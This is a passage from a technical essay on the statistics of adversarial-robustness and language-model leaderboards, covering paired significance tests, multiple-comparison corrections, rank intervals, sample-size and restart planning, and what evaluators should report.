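Ranks 38 to 58 form a longer cluster, with 21 networks between 58.09% and 56.03%. The largest gap between neighbours is 37 images, which is significant only if at most 356 images, or 3.6%, are discordant. The first and last networks are 206 images apart, and for a pair chosen in advance, a lead of that size is significant however many images are discordant. The cluster therefore contains real differences, but the table isn't enough to rank its members reliably.

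Similar networks can be just as hard to compare. The ninth and tenth entries have the same architecture and both used 20 million synthetic training images, so their scores come closer than most to a comparison of training methods. The ninth entry leads by 42 images, which is significant if no more than 4.6% of the images are discordant. There is also only one checkpoint for each method.

### The top three on CIFAR-100

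On CIFAR-100, the first three networks in the April 2026 table from RobustBench score 42.66%, 42.25% and 41.80%. The table below gives the largest discordant share at which each lead is still significant, first for a pair chosen in advance and then with a correction for testing all three pairs:

| Pair | Lead (images) | One pair chosen in advance | All three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 41 | 4.4% | 2.9% |
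| Second and third | 45 | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| First and third | 86 | 19% | 13% |

The first network is probably more robust than the third, but its lead over the second is harder to judge. The second is a copy of the first with a MeanSparse component, so their results may well differ on only a few images. However, their best-known scores come from different attacks. The first network's score comes from a recent attack called MALT, the second's from an attack adapted to the MeanSparse component, and the third's from an adaptive version of AutoAttack.

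The ranking also doesn't reflect a much larger difference in accuracy on unaltered images. The third network, MixedNUTS, classifies 83.08% of these images correctly, compared with 75.22% for the first, a lead of 7.86 points. It ranks lower because only robust accuracy affects rank, and its robust accuracy is 0.86 points lower.

### An ImageNet record by four images

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported a new ImageNet record of 59.64% under AutoAttack, up from 59.56% for the previous best network. It followed RobustBench's specifications, which call for 5,000 validation images. The paper's main table confirms this number, because all 36 of its ImageNet accuracies end in an even digit. Scores on 5,000 images must do so, while scores on the full 50,000 would end in an odd digit about half the time.

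The record was therefore a lead of four images, 2,982 against 2,978. A lead of four is not significant under the exact McNemar test, however much the two sets of images overlap. Amini and colleagues measured an ordinary accuracy of 73.58% for another ImageNet network that RobustBench lists at 73.44%, a difference of seven images between two evaluations of the same unchanged network.

Amini and colleagues considered significance tests unnecessary because they add their component after training, so no training randomness enters, and because AutoAttack gives nearly the same score every time. Both points are fair, but they cover only two of the four sources of error. Repeated runs don't reveal the other two, the choice of images and the strength of the search. The search turned out to matter most, since the network's best-known score is now 58.22%, which is 71 images below the record and 13 below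 the network it was built from.

In the May 2026 copy of the software guide, the leading ImageNet network has 59.68% robust accuracy and the second still has 59.56%. The lead is six images, the smallest that could be significant. It would be significant only if the first network withstood the attack on every image that the second did, which is very unlikely for two separately trained networks.

### Correcting for many comparisons

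A 5% significance level limits false positives for one comparison chosen in advance, but a reader who looks through a leaderboard for significant gaps makes many. If 98 pairs of equally robust networks were each tested at the 5% level, about five pairs would appear to differ.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons $m$, which keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but finds more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If all pairs of neighbours in the CIFAR-10 table had 8% discordant images, 28 gaps would be significant without a correction, 17 with Bonferroni and 19 with Holm.

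The number of comparisons depends on the claim. Comparing one network with all the others takes 98 tests. Sorting the table takes more, because the scores themselves decide which networks become neighbours, and a claim about the whole order involves all 4,851 pairs. These are the leads needed on 10,000 images, using the Bonferroni threshold:

| Discordant share | One pair (points) | 98 pairs (points) | All 4,851 pairs (points) |
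|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 8% | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 22% | 0.92 | 1.63 | 2.07 |
| 100% (upper limit) | 1.96 | 3.48 | 4.41 |

Readers who have only the printed scores can use the last row. The discordant images can't outnumber the test images, so a lead of more than 4.41 points is significant for any pair in the table, even after correcting for comparisons among all pairs.

The correction for multiple comparisons grows with the leaderboard because each new network adds a comparison with every earlier one. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench in 2021, this table had 63 entries, which make 1,953 pairs. The 10,000 test images stay the same as entries are added.

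Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared nine language models using their published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Each of the three would have been significant if tested alone with the usual unpaired formula, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' answers as independent. A paired test, which compares answers question by question, would probably have found more of the gaps significant.

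### Confidence intervals for ranks

The same tests give a confidence interval for a rank. Compare one network with the other 98, correcting for 98 comparisons. If $L$ networks are significantly better and $W$ are significantly worse, then with at least 95% confidence the network's true rank lies between

$$L+1 \quad\text{and}\quad 99-W$$

The true rank here means its position if all the networks were tested on an unlimited supply of similar images with the same attacks. For six entries in the CIFAR-10 table, the intervals would be:

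| Printed rank | Score | 5% discordant | 8% discordant | 22% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.71% | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 71.07% | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| 22 | 62.79% | 19 to 24 | 19 to 24 | 16 to 26 |
| 48 | 57.14% | 40 to 53 | 38 to 56 | 37 to 59 |
| 65 | 53.42% | 62 to 69 | 61 to 70 | 60 to 70 |
| 80 | 43.93% | 79 to 82 | 78 to 82 | 78 to 82 |

The width depends mainly on how crowded that part of the table is. Near the top, where neighbours are often half a point or more apart, a rank is accurate to within a place or two. In the middle, it could be off by ten places. The calculation assumes the same discordant share for every pair. A network and its modified copy would disagree on fewer images, so an evaluator with the per-image outcomes might separate first and second place.

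### Why the winner's score is too high

The network in first place is there partly because it is robust and partly because the test images happened to suit it. Luck that helps every network equally does not affect the order. The rest does, and the discordant images show how large it is. The difference between two similar scores has variance $d/n$, and half of that belongs to each network, so the luck specific to one network has a standard deviation of

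$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

This is 0.20 points for a discordant share of 8% and 0.33 points for 22%. If 21 networks were equally robust, the highest score among them would be too high by about 0.38 points on average at the 8% share and 0.63 points at the 22% share. The bias is much smaller when one network is clearly more robust than the rest, because luck then has little influence on which network scores highest.

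Records have a similar bias. Suppose a new network is exactly as robust as the current leader and 8% of the images are discordant. If the leader's score was neither lucky nor unlucky, the new network takes first place about half the time, and when it does, its lead averages 0.23 points. A series of such records would look like steady progress even though robustness had not improved.

Choices made on the test images add to the effect. Amini and colleagues tried eight settings of their component's threshold and report ImageNet results for all eight on test images only. Moving the threshold one step from their chosen setting lowered the score under AutoAttack's first attack by 18 images in one direction and raised it by three in the other. Their record lead was four images, so the choice of threshold could move the score by more than the lead.

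An incomplete search for adversarial examples gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. Sorting by this bound favours networks whose bound is furthest above their true robust accuracy, which also biases the scores at the top of the table upward.

### Why one error bar per network is not enough

Wang points out that a single margin of error on each row cannot represent all the paired comparisons between models. Two similar models may have a very small paired error between them and a much larger one against a third.

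A simple calculation shows the conflict. For error bars to work, each network $i$ needs a number $e_i$ such that the paired standard error for any two networks is

$$\text{SE}_{ij} = \sqrt{e_i^2 + e_j^2}$$

Take the first and fourth networks on CIFAR-10 and their MeanSparse copies, in second and seventh place. Suppose that each network and its copy disagree on 2% of the images, while networks from different families disagree on 22%. In squared points, the two comparisons within families require

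$$e_1^2+e_2^2 = 0.02, \qquad e_4^2+e_7^2 = 0.02$$

so the four squares add up to 0.04. But the comparisons between families require

$$e_1^2+e_4^2 = 0.22, \qquad e_2^2+e_7^2 = 0.22$$

and now the same four squares add up to 0.44. No set of error bars satisfies both. With small bars, readers would see differences between families that may not exist, and with large ones they would miss real differences within a family.

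Existing leaderboards get around this by discarding information specific to each pair of models. According to Wang, Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers from language models, combines each model's results against all opponents into one rating with one interval. CRUXEval compares every model with a fixed reference model. On tests where Wang's rule of thumb holds, a single typical error is good enough for the whole table. That is less likely on RobustBench, where some entries are modified copies of others.

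### Neighbouring ranks on a language-model leaderboard

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares the top ten models on the Open LLM Leaderboard using each model's result on every question in MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. RobustBench does not publish such per-example results. For each of the nine pairs of models adjacent in rank, Kotawala calculated how many questions a paired test would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% probability. A pair counts as unresolved if it would need more than the 12,032 questions available.

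| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed if grouped by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | about 1,700 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 778 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | about 34,200 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 432 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 5,786 | 39,009 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | over 800,000 | over 10 million |
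| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | about 13,100 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | over 280,000 | over 1 million |

Four of the nine pairs are unresolved if the questions are treated as independent, and six if questions on the same subject are treated as related. Whether a pair can be resolved depends as much on the correlation between the two models' answers as on the gap in their scores. The third and fourth models are only 0.10 points apart, but they answer so similarly that about three times as many questions would settle their order. The sixth and seventh have nearly the same gap, but their answers are much less correlated, so no realistic test could separate them.

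The gap of 6.61 points between ranks 4 and 5 is large, but it comes mostly from a few subjects. A different selection of subjects could have produced a much smaller gap, so whether it supports ranking one model above the other depends on whether the claim is about these 14 subjects or about knowledge in general.

Kotawala's standard is stricter than ordinary significance because it counts a pair as resolved only if the lead is at least 2.80 standard errors, rather than 1.96. An unresolved gap can therefore have a small p-value, and Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the measure adds no information to the p-value. In a HellaSwag comparison close in size to the CIFAR-10 case, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with p-values of 0.049 by the normal approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. Those figures imply about 550 discordant questions, or 5.5%. Two thirds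 of neighbouring entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are less than half a point apart.

Leaderboards for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, can have far fewer test items. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours (Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*), so each is worth one percentage point, as much as 100 images on CIFAR-10. An attack that succeeds on 90 of the 100 has a 95% Wilson interval from 82.6% to 94.5%. Because of the six-item floor, two attacks or two defences must differ by at least six points before the exact test can separate them.

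### An interval for a rank correlation

Researchers also use leaderboard ranks to check faster tests. Talluri examined a measure that predicts robustness from the distances between classes inside a network. It requires no attack and runs about 30 times faster than AutoAttack. Talluri compared the measure's ranking of ten RobustBench networks with their ranking by robust accuracy and reported a Kendall correlation of 0.82 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.93). This correlation is the share of network pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

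The printed scores disagree on three of the 45 pairs, which gives a slightly different correlation of (42 − 3)/45 = 0.87. RobustBench lists at least three of the ten scores for different networks than the ones named. For example, the 71.07% attributed to a network by Pang and colleagues is the score of Robust Principles.

An interval helps, because ten networks is a small sample, but it covers only the uncertainty about which networks were included. The fast measure and the leaderboard disagree on the order of three pairs, whose robust accuracies differ by 0.38, 0.46 and 0.51 points. Differences this small may be due to chance, and if the leaderboard order of all three pairs were reversed, the correlation would be exactly 1. Counting these pairs as errors penalises the fast measure for not reproducing an order that the leaderboard can't establish.

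### The case for plain ranks

A rank needs no margin of error if it only describes how networks scored on a fixed test. All the CIFAR-10 networks were tested on the same 10,000 images, and the one in first place has the highest score under the strongest attacks tried so far. The test is also better controlled than most comparisons in papers, because the maintainers run the standard attacks themselves and require a public description of each method. The order is still provisional, since a stronger attack can lower any score.

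Croce and colleagues built the leaderboard to identify the most successful ideas in robust training and to track progress. Small ranking errors between neighbouring entries do little harm to these aims. An early network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the leading one, from 2024, has 73.71%. Many of the improvements in between were too small to confirm individually, but the total gain of almost 30 points is too large to be due to the chance selection of test images. Listing only statistically significant improvements would also have hidden some real ones.

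They are cautious about small gaps between attacks. On one much-studied CIFAR-10 network, the best attack led the second by 0.03 points, and the second led the third by 0.04. They recommend testing new attacks on many networks instead of one or two. The equivalent for a new training method would be results on several test sets and architectures.

Ranks that are further apart have been stable. The top three networks in the CIFAR-10 table in 2021 are now 11th, 13th and 15th, in the same order and with unchanged best-known scores. The current leader is 7.15 points ahead of the best of them, far more than the 4.41 points that would be enough to distinguish any pair in the table.

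## How many images and restarts a given difference needs

Half of the gaps between neighbouring entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are 0.26 points or less. Before running any attack, an evaluator can work out whether a test set is large enough to detect a gap of that size. The number of restarts needs a separate calculation.

### Power and sample size

A significance test can wrongly report a difference between two equally robust networks, which is rare at the 5% level, or it can miss a real difference. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing that difference.

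Suppose that network A's true lead over network B is $D$ and that the two disagree on a share $d$ of the images. On $n$ shared images, the measured lead varies around $D$ with a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, the paired standard error for a small lead. It is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the mean, so for 80% power that point has to fall on the significance threshold:

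$$D - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d}{D^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{d}{D^2}$$

Both $d$ and $D$ are fractions here, so half a point is 0.005. These are the numbers of images needed:

| True difference (points) | 2% discordant | 8% discordant | 22% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 390 | 1,600 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 6,300 | 17,000 |
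| 0.5 | 6,300 | 25,000 | 69,000 |
| 0.25 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 276,000 |
| 0.1 | 157,000 | 628,000 | 1,727,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of images needed. A gap of 0.26 points requires about 23,000 images if 2% are discordant and 93,000 if 8% are.

Kotawala checked the paired formula on three pairs of language models. In 1,000 resampled tests per pair, each using the number of questions the formula gave, McNemar's test detected the difference 80% to 83% of the time. In simulations with 500 items, the exact test had a median power of 76%, versus 79% for the normal approximation, so it needs roughly a tenth more items.

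Standard power calculators can mislead because many of them assume two separate samples. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65% and 60%, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.30. The correct paired sample size is 1,028. G*Power and a common R package give 736 per group for separate samples, and a user who multiplies that by $1-0.30$ to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the correct size.

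### What a fixed test set can detect

Usually the number of images is fixed, and the evaluator wants to know the detectable difference. Turning the formula round gives

$$D = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

| Images | 2% discordant (points) | 8% discordant (points) | 22% discordant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

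The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. If 8% of them are discordant, researchers can't reliably detect a true difference of half a percentage point, however much computing they use. ImageNet allows a larger test, since RobustBench uses only 5,000 of its 50,000 validation images. For CIFAR-10, researchers would have to collect new photographs or look for the same gain on several other test sets.

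The detectable difference is larger than the smallest significant lead. With 8% discordant images, the smallest significant lead on 10,000 images is 0.55 points, but a network whose true lead is 0.55 points would measure that high only half the time. A network whose true lead is 0.26 points would do so about 15% of the time, and its measured lead would then be more than twice its true one. Small gains that pass a significance test on CIFAR-10 are therefore likely to be exaggerated.

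An evaluator who doesn't know $d$ can estimate it from a pilot run. If 40 of 500 images are discordant, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 5.9% to 10.7%. Detecting a half-point difference would then take between about 19,000 and 34,000 images.

Testing many pairs raises the number of images needed. With a Bonferroni correction for the 98 pairs of neighbours on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, each comparison needs 2.4 times as many images. Adding images until the difference becomes significant is also repeated testing, and the ordinary 5% threshold does not account for it. For a set of 12,032 questions, Kotawala calculated that a test would need about 2.15 times as many questions to stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results.

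### When to stop restarting

The evaluator records how many additional images each attempt breaks. If every uncertain image has the same chance of breaking per attempt, these counts shrink by a constant factor $g$ from one attempt to the next. If the latest attempt broke $b$ images, the number that further attempts would still break is

$$b\,(g+g^2+g^3+\dots) = \frac{b\,g}{1-g}$$

A reasonable rule is to stop when this number is less than a fifth of the lead the evaluator wants to claim. A lead of half a percentage point on 10,000 images is 50 images, so the limit would be ten.

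In the earlier example, 100 uncertain images each break in one attempt out of five. The first four attempts break 20, 16, 13 and 10 of them on average, so $g$ is 0.8. An evaluator who stopped as soon as an attempt broke fewer than five images would stop after the eighth, with about 17 images still to break. Under the rule above, the evaluator would continue to the 11th attempt, which leaves about nine.

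Single counts this small are noisy, so it is better to add them up in blocks. In the example, three successive blocks of five attempts break about 67, 22 and 7 images. Each block breaks a third as many as the one before, which leaves about 3.5 images for all later attempts. In practice the uncertain images differ in difficulty, and the easiest break first. The counts then shrink more slowly with each block, so the formula gives a minimum for the number of images left to break.

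Even if many restarts in a row break no images, some very difficult images may still be breakable. If 20 restarts in a row break none, the 95% upper limit on the average number broken per restart is about 0.15. The earlier example of 100 images that each break once in 1,000 attempts would average 0.1 per restart, which is within that limit.

If one network appears more robust than another, it needs the longer attack search, because further attempts on the weaker network can only widen the gap between them.

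The stopping rule fails when an attack fails for a systematic reason. If a network's gradients are zero or misleading, the attack may fail from every starting point, and the evaluator will see no new broken images and stop at once. The evaluator then needs a different attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which advises evaluators to design attacks for the specific defence, use several kinds of attack and check that each has converged. An evaluator should apply the stopping rule only after taking these steps.

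Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how much a longer search changes the score. They built sets of attacks with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image, and ran them on 20 CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images per network. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, tripling the budget lowered the CIFAR-10 scores by at most 0.3 points and the ImageNet scores by at most 0.6. Under the $\ell_1$ limit, which caps the sum of all the changes to an image, the same increase lowered scores by up to 3.2 points. An attack may therefore need more restarts under one limit than under another.

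More restarts also did not make up for using different attacks. In the largest $\ell_\infty$ set, restarts took 8,700 of the 12,000 passes. On the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing, AutoAttack gave scores 0.2 points lower on average, with at most 6,691 passes per image. They had chosen their attacks to work well across all perturbation sizes, which puts those attacks at a disadvantage at the single size where AutoAttack ran.

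### What an evaluation costs

The last two columns of this table follow from the AutoAttack running times that Croce and colleagues measured in 2021 on one V100 graphics processor:

| Test set and limit | Architecture | Robust accuracy | Hours | Seconds per test image | Seconds per surviving image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | WRN-28-10 | 62.82% | 11.8 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | WRN-28-10 | 78.80% | 15.1 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
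| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | WRN-34-10 | 28.84% | 6.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ (5,000 images) | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

The two CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture and need almost the same amount of computation per surviving image, because survivors go through all four attacks. The counts by Scionis and colleagues show the same pattern. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, AutoAttack's average number of passes per image was close to 190 plus 96 for every percentage point of robust accuracy. A surviving image therefore takes nearly 10,000 passes, and any other image about 190 on average.

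At 4.2 seconds per image, testing two networks on the 6,300 images needed for a one-point difference (with 8% of images discordant) would take about 15 hours. Half a point would take 59 hours, and a tenth of a point about two months, though newer processors are faster. The number of images, rather than computing time, limits the measurement of differences of around half a point on CIFAR-10.

### More images or more restarts

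In language-model tests, repeating each question averages out the randomness in the answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging repeated attacks on an ordinary robust classifier barely reduces the detectable difference, because the scores vary by only a few images between runs. Restarts help by finding successful attacks on more images, and how much they help depends on the networks.

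Suppose that the budget for each of two networks is 10,000 attempts, where one attempt is one run of an attack on one image. On network A, 1% of the images are uncertain and break in one attempt out of five. Network B has no uncertain images and is really 0.2 points more robust. The two networks disagree on 8% of the images, and about 60% of images survive the first attempt and need another. The table shows how far A's measured lead would be from the truth. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two before it:

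| Attempts per image | Images within the budget | Excess in A's lead (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 6,200 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2,900 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1,550 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Five attempts on 2,900 images give the smallest total error, but that error is still three times the true difference, so no way of dividing this budget would settle which network is more robust.

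If the attack misses about the same number of images on both networks, however, the evaluator should use all the test images before adding restarts. For most of the CIFAR-10 networks tested by Liu, Peng and Tang, a stronger search changed the gaps in robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points, well below the standard error of 0.28 points on the full test set. A network with an unusual component needs the harder search first.

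As a compromise, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the test images and cuts each gradient attack from 100 steps to 40, which reduces the total number of steps to a tenth. The paper argues that attacks on vulnerable images often succeed early, but acknowledges that the shorter attacks miss some borderline images. With 8% discordant images, 2,500 images can detect a difference of 1.6 points. Running the full 100 steps on 1,000 images would have taken the same total number of steps, but the smallest detectable difference would have been 2.5 points.

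Much shorter attacks can come close to the full result. To compare robustness across classes, Croce and colleagues ran a targeted attack on the whole test set with 60 steps per image, 20 towards each of three wrong classes. The scores differed from those of the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average, which is accurate enough for comparing classes but not for ranking neighbours on a leaderboard.

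### Getting more from the same computation

AutoAttack skips misclassified images and stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds. This avoids about a third of the passes for a network with 68% robust accuracy and almost nine tenths for one with 10%. For the 68% network, about 99% of the remaining passes go to images that withstand every attack, so reducing the total much further requires running fewer passes on those images.

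One option is to stop attacking the most difficult images. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, sort the images by loss before every restart and drop those with the lowest loss, which are the furthest from being misclassified. They drop a larger share with each restart and attack the remaining images for longer. They also record which starting directions succeeded in the first round and favour similar ones later. Their attack gave lower robust accuracies than existing methods on all of the nearly 50 defended networks they tested, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. Dropped images count as robust, so the score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. But the method relies on loss to indicate difficulty, and loss may be a poor guide for a network with misleading gradients.

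Another option is to run a cheap attack on every image and the full sequence on a random sample of the survivors. If a share $R_1$ of all images survives the cheap attack and the full sequence then breaks a share $f$ of the sampled survivors, the estimated score is

$$R_1\,(1-f)$$

Suppose that the faster attack leaves 60.5% of 10,000 images correctly classified and that the full sequence would have left 60.0%. If the full sequence were run on 1,000 sampled survivors, about eight would break. The resulting estimate of the full-set score has a standard error of 0.16 points, compared with 1.5 points for a full attack on 1,000 images drawn from the whole test set. At the speeds measured by Croce and colleagues, this would take about two hours instead of 12. The sampling error for new photographs stays the same, because the test set is no larger.

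A short attack can also rule out a weak network. Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking a new network with the 4,000-pass set and comparing its score with that of an established network that has already been attacked with all 12,000 passes on the same images. If the new network scores lower, the evaluator can reject it after a third of the passes, because more passes cannot raise its score. In their example, the new network scored 36.0% and the established one 66.7% at the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit. The established network's score is also an upper bound, so when the scores are close, a stronger attack on that network could still reverse the order.

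### Estimating robust accuracy from logit margins

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, estimate a network's robust accuracy on the full test set by attacking only a small part of it. They use the logit margin, the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest scores for an unaltered image. Computing it takes a single forward pass. In many robust networks, images with larger logit margins also need larger perturbations to change the answer, a property that they call margin consistency. The method has four steps:

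1. Draw a random subset of the test images, for example 500.
2. Run the FAB attack on each one to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and label the image robust if that perturbation exceeds the limit.
3. Find the logit-margin threshold that best reproduces the subset's robust accuracy.
4. Over the full test set, count the images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above the threshold.

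The fourth step corrects for an unusually easy or difficult subset, because an easy subset also contains more images with large margins. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the estimate on ten random subsets of each size and compared the results with AutoAttack scores. The estimates were already good with 100 images for some networks, and the average error was below 2 points with 300 or more images for most.

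That is a modest gain, since the plain score on 300 random images would be off by about 2.2 points on average for a network near 60%. Part of the remaining error comes from the attack used for calibration. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracies from FAB and AutoAttack differed by 1.3 points on average. The method can help screen many checkpoints or a very large collection of images, but its errors are much larger than the gaps between leaderboard neighbours. Its result is also an estimate, not an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it counts some images as broken that nobody has attacked.

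The method fails if the logit margin predicts robustness poorly. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the rank correlation between logit margins and the smallest successful perturbations for 32 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of them, but only 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two, whose accuracy estimates were poor. They trained a small extra network to predict a better margin, which raised those two correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. Training it required distance estimates for 5,000 images, so it saves little computation on a test set of 10,000.

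Using margins to decide which images to attack is safer. Suppose a network is robust on 5% of the images in the 35% of the test set with the smallest margins, on half of the next 20%, and on 95% of the rest. Attacking 1,000 images at random gives a standard error of 1.6 points. If the evaluator instead takes about 280, 360 and 360 images from the three groups and weights each group's result by its share of the test set, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, the same as for a random sample of 3,300 images. If the margins turn out to be uninformative, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

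### What to report

Readers can test a claimed difference for themselves if a paper includes:

- **The outcome for every image.** Chandrahas uses a simple table with one row per item and model, containing the item's number, the model's name and the score. Saved adversarial images let others confirm each success.
- **The test images.** A list of image numbers is best, along with the perturbation limit and the preprocessing.
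- **The attack.** This covers its loss function, steps, attempts per image (including the first), random seeds and software versions, for every network compared.
- **The number of images broken at each stage.** Counts for each attack and restart show whether the search was still making progress when it ended.
- **The paired result.** Papers should give the number of discordant images on each side, the difference with its 95% interval, and how many comparisons the researchers made.
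- **The detectable difference.** Kotawala recommends the ratio of the number of test items to the number needed for 80% power at the observed gap. A ratio below 1 means that the test set is too small.
- **The training runs.** Readers need to know how many copies the researchers trained and which images they used to choose the checkpoint.
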